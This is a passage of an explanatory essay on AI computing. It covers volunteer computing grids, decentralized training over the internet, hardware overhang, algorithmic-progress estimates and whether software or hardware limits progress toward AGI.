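A model may contain tens of thousands of states, but multiplying by T ten thousand times still takes far less computer time than simulating the atoms for ten thousand intervals. In 2010, Folding@home used this method to model the folding of a small protein called NTL9 over 1.52 milliseconds, although each simulation covered only about a hundredth of that time.

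The method works only if a protein's chance of moving to another state depends on its current state alone, not on earlier ones. If researchers group two different shapes into the same state, the model can give the wrong timescales, and they may need to test several groupings to detect the error. The approach also depends on facts about proteins, so it doesn't provide a general way to break a long chain of steps into short ones. Nobody has a similar shortcut for one long mathematical proof or the successive updates of a neural network.

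### What the 2020 peak counted

In early 2020, Folding@home began to simulate proteins of the coronavirus, and so many people joined that its total throughput reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s on 12 April. Epoch AI notes that this was more than all the TOP500 supercomputers combined at the time. It was also more than LineShine sustains on HPL today.

The comparison makes the volunteer grid look faster than it is. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the project's figures for 25 March, when it announced that it had passed 1.5 exaFLOP/s. The figures include two totals, 0.77 exaFLOP/s and 1.55 "x86" exaFLOP/s. The second total counts the operations that an ordinary x86 processor would have needed to do the same work. It is higher because a graphics chip can calculate some functions, such as exponentials, in one operation where an x86 processor needs several. The two totals are the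 same for the Mac computers, which contributed no graphics chips.

If the April peak used the same convention, the hardware was running at about 1.2 native exaFLOP/s. That would be less than the TOP500 supercomputers' combined 1.65 exaFLOP/s in November 2019.

The total also included every machine that had returned at least one result in the previous 50 days. On 25 March, it covered 4.6 million processor cores and about 436,000 graphics chips, but Shilov points out that they weren't all online at once. *Statistics (not the usual...)*, a thread on the project's forum, adds that some machines had dropped out and that the project might have counted others twice. One contributor concludes that the figure shows the grid's potential capacity rather than the capacity in use.

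The method of counting could make a large difference. In another thread, *F@H OS Stats*, a user saw the total rise from 47,344 to 473,938 trillion FLOP/s when the format of the statistics page changed overnight. New volunteers may explain some of the increase, but they are unlikely to have multiplied the grid's capacity by ten in one night.

By March 2023, the total had fallen to 29.8 petaFLOP/s, about an eightieth of the peak. Even if only the earlier figure uses the x86 convention, the decline is about fortyfold. Volunteers probably lost enthusiasm as the pandemic faded, but that may not be the only reason. *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a user's comparison of archived statistics, suggests that activity had dropped below its pre-pandemic level in 2018.

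### Why a grid's total is misleading for AI

When many chips train a language model, each usually handles a different part of the batch, and they must all combine their results before the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that this can happen several times a second.

An update contains one number for every parameter. At 16 bits per number, an update for a model with 10 billion parameters is 160 billion bits. A link of 400 gigabits a second, which is common inside AI data centres, carries that in 0.4 seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits a second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Sending all the updates in a run of 100,000 would take 11 hours over the fast link and five years over the slow one.

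Adding volunteers would raise the grid's FLOP/s but wouldn't shorten the exchange of updates, because each new volunteer would also have 20 billion bytes to send. In this respect, the exchange is like the serial part of a program in Amdahl's law.

Larger models take longer to train over home internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging one update for a model with the 671-billion-parameter design of DeepSeek's V3 would take about eight days at a typical US home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The whole training run would take about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange to ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

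### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets participants work alone for much longer. It goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on different text for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one subtracts the weights it started with from its new weights and sends the difference.
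4. The participants average the differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from there.

If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the delay per step is:

160 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^8 bits a second ÷ 500 steps = 3.2 seconds

A delay of about 3 seconds per step is tolerable if a step takes, say, 20 seconds to compute. Participants must also receive the combined update, which adds to the delay unless they can do it at the same time.

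The copies of the model diverge while participants train them separately, and averaging them usually gives a worse result than training one shared copy together. With few participants, the loss is small. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the loss grows by the same factor with each eightfold increase, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result, so they would achieve only as much as about 1,700 participants without the loss. Nobody has tried this with that many participants, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

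Developers can also make each update smaller. With 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the 10-billion-parameter update takes less than seven minutes to send. They can also send only the largest changes and store the smaller ones until they have added up. A refinement called Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, while training continues on the rest. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 in total.

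DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, and training takes several times as much memory as the weights alone, so volunteers whose computers have too little memory can't take part. The alternative is to give each participant only some of the layers. Every batch then has to pass from one participant to the next, but doubling the width of the layers only doubles the communication while quadrupling the computation, so the connection becomes less of a bottleneck as models grow. The company Pluralis has used a compressed version of this approach to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network.

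### Models trained and served over the internet

The table lists the largest models trained from scratch over the internet. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the first three. The figure for Covenant-72B follows from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training computation, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
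| Protocol Model | Pluralis | 8 billion | within Epoch AI's range |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | within Epoch AI's range |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI (Templar) | 72 billion | about 4.8 × 10^23 |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and sent its updates as 8-bit numbers. The participants alternated about 38 minutes of training with seven minutes of exchanging updates, so they lost about 16% of the time to communication. Epoch AI finds that the model was about as capable as an ordinary model trained with a similar amount of computation, which suggests that the method did little harm at that size.

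Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has the most parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone could join, with a system that checked each participant's updates and rewarded the useful ones. Templar, the network behind the run, pays participants in cryptocurrency. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The computation used falls within Epoch AI's range for the earlier models, so the run wasn't clearly larger than all of them by that measure.

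*Covenant-72B* describes the model as broadly competitive with ordinary models of similar size. BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company, reports in its post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) that the model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is close to the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was released in 2023 and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B got a similar result with little more than half the computation, but its developers could also draw on almost three more years of progress in methods and data.

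Home computers did very little of this work. According to Clark, each participant in Covenant-72B supplied eight B200s, Nvidia chips a generation newer than the H100, in a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70 participants. INTELLECT-1 had about 30 contributors, who also provided servers with data-centre chips. As in Folding@home, many owners contribute to one project, but their hardware is much closer to what an AI company would use.

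Grids are better suited to the part of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The attempts are independent, so participants can generate them separately and send back only text. In its INTELLECT-2 project, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers or servers this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as the ones that adjusted the weights. But Prime Intellect used a single cluster for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

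Network latency slows Petals, a volunteer system for running trained models. Each volunteer's computer holds a few of a model's layers, and every token has to pass through all the layers in order. If a token passes through ten homes and each adds a network delay of 50 milliseconds, the delays alone take half a second, however fast the volunteers' chips are. Petals' developers reported up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B. The system let people use models too large for their own computers, but much more slowly than a chat service.

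If the model fits on one home computer, the volunteers' computers don't have to exchange data. A hundred thousand people could each run a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, with each copy answering a different question. A volunteer grid could therefore supply many small AI systems much more easily than one large one.

### How far internet training could grow

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI found that computation for training over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, models trained over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

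According to the same article, they probably won't, mainly because they have too little hardware. Templar, the largest active network it identified, had an effective rate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of the rate Fairwater Atlanta could devote to training. That rate may not be typical. At that rate, training Covenant-72B would take six days, but Epoch AI wrote in late December that the run was under way, and the developers announced the model on 10 March. Unless they finished training long before the announcement, the average rate was far lower.

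BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the network planned a model with a trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would require 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take more than four years at Templar's rate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A design that uses only part of the model for each token would need much less computation.

To estimate how large such networks could become, Epoch AI looks at two that already exist. At its peak rate, Folding@home would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of almost a gigawatt, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the largest internet networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large. Training runs could then keep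 growing at the current rate for another three to six years.

The lower figure uses Folding@home's total without correcting for the x86 convention or the machines that were offline. But home graphics chips are much faster than in 2020, particularly at low precision, so a grid of the same size could do more today. The Bitcoin figure shows how much hardware people will buy if they expect to profit from it. Bitcoin machines can't train neural networks, so their owners would have to spend the money again on other chips. They would do so only if they could earn as much from a scattered network as from renting those chips to an AI company.

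Bandwidth seems to be a smaller problem for the networks than their lack of chips. Epoch AI thinks existing methods, used together, could probably train models as large as today's leading ones over the internet, though nobody has tested the full combination at that size. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and the site has since doubled in capacity. Folding@home at its peak would have needed more than three months for one such run.

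Large companies may use similar methods to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a community over the internet from training by one company across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a company training run that would use 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Few places can supply that much power to one customer. The company would own or rent every chip and could lay its own fibre between the sites, so it would avoid the shortage of hardware and most of the shortage of bandwidth. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split training across distant sites.

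## Is the remaining limit software or hardware?

The belief that computers are already powerful enough for AGI usually rests on a short argument:

1. Some number of FLOP/s is enough for human-level thought.
2. Existing machines exceed that number.
3. Those machines are not yet AGI.
4. So what is missing is software.

The first two premises hold up fairly well. The largest AI data centre has a theoretical 8-bit peak of almost 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which exceeds even the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers more than 90% likely to be enough. It might still have too little memory, or be too slow at work that has to run in sequence. Whether the third premise holds depends on how strictly one reads "most cognitive work about as well as people can".

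The conclusion is less secure because a neural network's software consists of a short program and a very long list of weights. The blog post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* guesses that the program for training and running a transformer would fit into 64 kilobytes. The weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and they come from training rather than being written by hand. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model.

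A company could therefore own enough hardware to run an AGI but not enough to make one. Running at 30% of its peak, the data centre Colossus 2 would take about 40 days to train the program in the earlier example, which needs 1,000 times as much experience as a 30-year-old has had. If the program needed a million times as much, training it there would take more than a century. These times are for one successful run, but developers don't know the right method in advance, so they also need computing time for runs that fail.

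### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when the hardware needed for some AI capability is available before the software that could use it. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that computers were held back only by running the wrong algorithms, which would mean a very large overhang. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the blogger hippke defined an overhang as sufficient computation but suboptimal algorithms, and tried to measure one.

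The size of the overhang affects how suddenly AGI could arrive. If the first AGI needs every chip in a large data centre, its owner can run only one copy until someone builds more hardware, but if it needs a thousandth of those chips, the owner can run a thousand copies immediately. Neural networks tend towards the second case, as hippke points out, because a cluster that can train one can run many copies.

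### One computer, 60,000 times faster

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that, as transistors approach the limit of how small they can get, faster computing will have to come mainly from better software, algorithms and chip designs. Leiserson's test, a well-known demonstration of wasted hardware, multiplied two tables of about 4,000 by 4,000 numbers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Charles Leiserson Project 5*, a simple Python program took about six hours, while an optimised program took less than half a second, making it about 60,000 times faster.

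Slides from a course at MIT CSAIL break down a similar run, which ended up 53,292 times as fast as it began.

| Version of the program | Seconds | Times as fast as Python | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 385 | 0.3% |
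| Work shared among cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Tables split into smaller blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

Python spends most of its time working out what each instruction means, while compiled languages such as C do that work before the program runs. Reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Processing the data in smaller blocks lets it reuse numbers while they are still in the cache. None of these changes reduces the amount of arithmetic, so the whole gain comes from keeping the arithmetic units busier.

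The experiment has limited implications for AGI because AI developers already use their hardware about as efficiently as its final program did. That program used 42% of the computer's peak, so further improvements of this kind could make it at most 2.4 times as fast. Meta used about 40% of its chips' peak to train Llama 3.1. Ordinary software may well waste a larger share of its hardware, but *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* warns that gains from improving software will be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns.

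A different way to save computation is to find a method that needs fewer operations. Chess programs give a long record of that.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. To test how little hardware a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have needed to play as well, hippke ran it against slower and slower versions of itself and measured the loss in Elo, the chess rating system. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 75%. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850.

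The first test suggested that Stockfish 8 would have reached that level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. In 2021 hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on old processors, and the estimate moved to 1997. In practice, chess programs did not reach that level on desktop computers until around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years.

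Halving the computation available to Stockfish 8 lowers its rating only slightly on fast hardware, but much more on slow hardware. At 17.5 million positions per move, it had a rating of 3,302, and halving the number of positions lowered that by 14 points. At the bottom of the range, going from 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered its rating by 335 points. hippke explains this by saying that no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine, and guesses that better chess software will never reduce the computation needed by more than a factor of 1,000.

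*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reverses the experiment. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. hippke attributes 50% to 70% of the improvement in rating to software and the rest to hardware, based only on very fast games. Gwern, a writer who collects examples of software speed-ups, lists a similar result for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, with new programs on old computers outperforming old programs on new computers.

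However, these experiments measure the overhang in hindsight. Nobody had Stockfish 8 in 1997, and its developers might not have been able to create it with the computers of the time. The developers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of fast games. Playing a thousand one-minute games in sequence takes 17 hours on a good desktop computer from 2021. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 would need about 22 years to examine as many positions. Programmers in 1995 could have used shorter games, but they would have learned less from each one. The software used to measure the overhang is therefore partly a product of later hardware.

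### How small a computer could run an AGI?

If future software could cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 or more, AGI might run on a much smaller machine than any estimate of the brain's computing capacity suggests. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* examines where the limit lies in order to determine which computers would be safe to leave in people's hands.

| Computer | Memory | FLOP/s | Could it run an AGI? |
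|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 home computer | 64 kilobytes | 25,000 | Almost certainly not |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1975 | 8 megabytes | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably not |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 gigabytes | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson, 2011 | 16 terabytes | 8 × 10^13 | Probably |
| Top-ten supercomputer, 2023 | 1,000 terabytes | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly |

The Commodore 64 has too little memory even for a plain list of 10,000 English words, which takes up about 76,000 bytes, and a fluent speaker knows about twice as many words and what they mean. The author's evidence against the Cray-1 is weaker. Programmers have had machines of that power for decades without producing an AGI, and evolution hasn't produced general intelligence in the fruit fly, whose brain has some 50 million synapses. Neither failure shows that no such program exists.

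The post reports much lower guesses from Yudkowsky, who suggested that a person could write a human-level AGI for a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could write one for a 286, a processor from the 1980s. This looks impossible with present methods. The Cray-1's memory would hold about 17 million weights at 4 bits each, a few thousandths of the number in a small language model today. His guesses therefore depend on a method that works quite differently from a neural network, and nobody can test them without that method.

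The Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, can run small language models. A model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each would take up 2 gigabytes and need 8 billion FLOP per token, so the Pi could produce at most 1.7 tokens a second, or about 6,000 an hour. Even if a model of that size were capable enough for Carlsmith's one-hour programming task, it could not write out much reasoning in that hour.

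The post's estimate for Watson understates the computation needed for training. The author writes that Google trained LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, at 123 trillion FLOP/s for 57.7 days, and concludes that Watson could have done the same in under a year. But that comes to 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, would cover only about 750 million tokens, far too few for a model of that size. The figure of 123 trillion FLOP/s is almost certainly the speed of one chip among many, so Watson could perhaps have run such a model but not trained it.

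### One model, two scores

Software can also improve a model after training. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports how OpenAI's newest model did on game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. A model takes this test through a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

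The foundation reported both scores for the same model on the same day. To solve the remaining third of the test, Astra needed a better way to keep track of what it had already tried or seen, although anyone who had seen only the first score might have concluded that it needed more training. Similar gains may be possible with other models.

The two scores don't show how much computation each harness used, and a harness that lets a model work for longer uses more hardware time to improve performance. Neither harness would enable a much weaker model to solve the puzzles. The foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra is AGI.

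### How fast AI methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less training computation a new model needs to match an older one's performance. If a model from this year matches last year's with a third of the computation, the rate is 3× a year. Estimates range from less than 2× to about 60× a year, mostly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3× a year from 2012 to 2023, or some 22,000× in total. It measures progress by how well models predict text, so it leaves out any gains developers make after pretraining.

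Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

The number k measures how much capability a model gains from more computation, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues found k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. It averaged 0.168. They then used k to calculate b for every other model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

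The result is very sensitive to k. It is 4× a year using only the Llama 2 models and 20× using only Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast others can match an existing level of capability using less computation. For each level, it fits a line over time to the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The lines suggest a rate of 16× to 60× a year from 2023 to 2025. The paper forecasts 20× for the following year, with a range of 2× to 200×. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, criticised the method but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

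Part of this fast rate may be an illusion. Newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests. Many also learn from the output of larger models, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT. When a small developer catches up this way, the saving in computation looks like better software, but the small model depends on the earlier, larger training run.

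| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores of leading models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, all training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Estimates that agree may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of a six-to-eight-month halving time describe different things. Two are about the cost of training, and the third is about the falling cost of running a model, a drop the post attributes mostly to distillation.

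### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much each one reduced the computation needed. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate reductions are multiplied. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested still left the total below a factor of 100.

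One explanation is that the largest savings in computation grow with the size of the training run. In a comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

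The second saving that depends on scale, a factor of 3.7, came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Including smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total saving of 3,360 times by 2023. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of that total. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which doesn't let the transformer's advantage grow with scale, attributes only about 20% of the gains to the transformer.

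If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions comes from using a few inventions on ever larger machines. If developers only trained the same transformers with more computation each year, their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Algorithmic progress has been much slower at small scales. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they assume for Moore's law.

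The evidence for this is limited, though. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 comes from extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers, while few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so LSTMs may scale better than they seem to.

Data may also explain part of the gain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) reports an experiment that combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The article adds that newer designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, since older designs tended to become unstable as they grew. The article also predicts that careful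 text selection will matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

### The case for hardware

In Ho and colleagues' data, the leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from larger training runs. If training runs had stopped growing, progress would have continued at slightly more than half its speed, or more slowly if some of the gains from better methods depend on scale.

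Finding better methods also takes computation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some changes to a model help little or even make it worse in small experiments, and are beneficial only in large ones. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A researcher who can run only small experiments would therefore reject some of the best ideas and keep some useless ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

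Hardware is hard to get in 2026 because memory and other components are scarce and electricity is limited. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 draws about 845 watts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the world's 34 million H100-equivalents would need about 29 gigawatts, and doubling the total with equally efficient chips would take another 29. More efficient chips reduce the need for power, but manufacturers still have to find memory for them.

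A chip shortage is only moderate evidence that hardware is the obstacle to AGI. Companies want more chips than they can buy, but they want many of them to serve customers. A company can therefore have too few chips for its business but enough for an AGI, if anyone knew how to build one.

People who think the limit is software can also cite recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and says better data is a more likely reason than methods that depend on scale. It also compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two took about the same computation to train, but the newer model does far better on a test of general knowledge.

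### Can more researchers replace more chips?

The dispute matters most for what happens once AI systems can do AI research, because the number of researchers could then grow much faster than the number of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour but the same data centre. It is unclear whether its methods would improve anywhere near 900 times as fast.

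Economists describe this with a number, r, which links the efficiency of AI software to the total research done so far:

software efficiency = constant × (total research effort)^r

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, the time needed to double cumulative research effort halves each time that effort quadruples, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, that time doubles instead, so progress slows. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

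Epoch AI's article gives one reason to raise those estimates and one to lower them. If software improves by 10× a year, rather than the 3× many assume, r should be about twice as high, because the calculation uses logarithms. But some of the gains attributed to research effort may have come from larger training runs, which would make r too high. The author thinks the second correction matters more and now considers a software explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible. He puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in one year at about 15%.

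*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such feedback loops together. The result depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Suppose that 1% better AI speeds up research by 0.9%, and 1% faster research improves AI by 0.8%. The product is 0.72, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.72%, then 0.52%, and so on, up to a total of about 3.6%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, and the loop would sustain itself. The paper's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are below that level but getting stronger. The paper also distinguishes narrow progress, such as better scores on tests of AI research, from improvement at work in general. An AI company could see rapid narrow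 progress without general improvement.

The simplest reason to doubt that labour can replace chips is that 900 times as many researchers would each have 1/900 of the data centre for their experiments. One reply is that better researchers would choose better experiments. They might also look for improvements that show up in small tests, like the data experiments described in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes a single H100 about seven hours at 40% of its peak, so a company with 100,000 chips could do more than 300,000 of them a day. The article reports AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better data just by testing many options. This would be less useful if the best data for small models isn't the best for large ones.

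A writer at Epoch AI also doubts that large improvements are possible without more computation, because he would expect people to have found them already. The usual answer is that a data centre full of tireless, very capable AI researchers could find things that a few thousand people have missed. Neither side has much evidence.

A shortage of data could slow AI progress even with good algorithms and plenty of chips. An AI system that learned every job from examples might need millions of recordings of people doing each one, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this and other data limits and concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

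### Observations that would favour each side

The two sides agree that software and hardware have both contributed to progress so far, but disagree about what would happen if either stopped improving. Several observations could help settle this.

| Observation | If software is the main limit | If hardware is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs stop growing for two years | Leading models keep improving at close to the old rate | Improvement slows to half or less |
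| Researchers test new methods on small models, then on large ones | The best small-scale methods usually stay the best | The order often changes |
| A company adds many AI researchers but no chips | Its methods improve much faster | Experiments queue for chips, and progress hardly changes |
| A small developer matches a leading model without learning from a larger one's output | This happens within a year or so | It takes several years |

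The first observation would be the most informative, but developers are unlikely to choose to stop for that long, and a forced stop would probably disrupt research in other ways. The third may come soonest, since AI companies could measure it internally. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and share.

Someone could also repeat the comparison between LSTMs and transformers at a larger scale. A transformer run of 10^22 FLOP, close to the size at which Gundlach and colleagues claim a 352-fold advantage, would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak. The LSTM runs would take longer because LSTMs use the chips less efficiently. A series of such runs would be cheap for a large AI company but expensive for a university.
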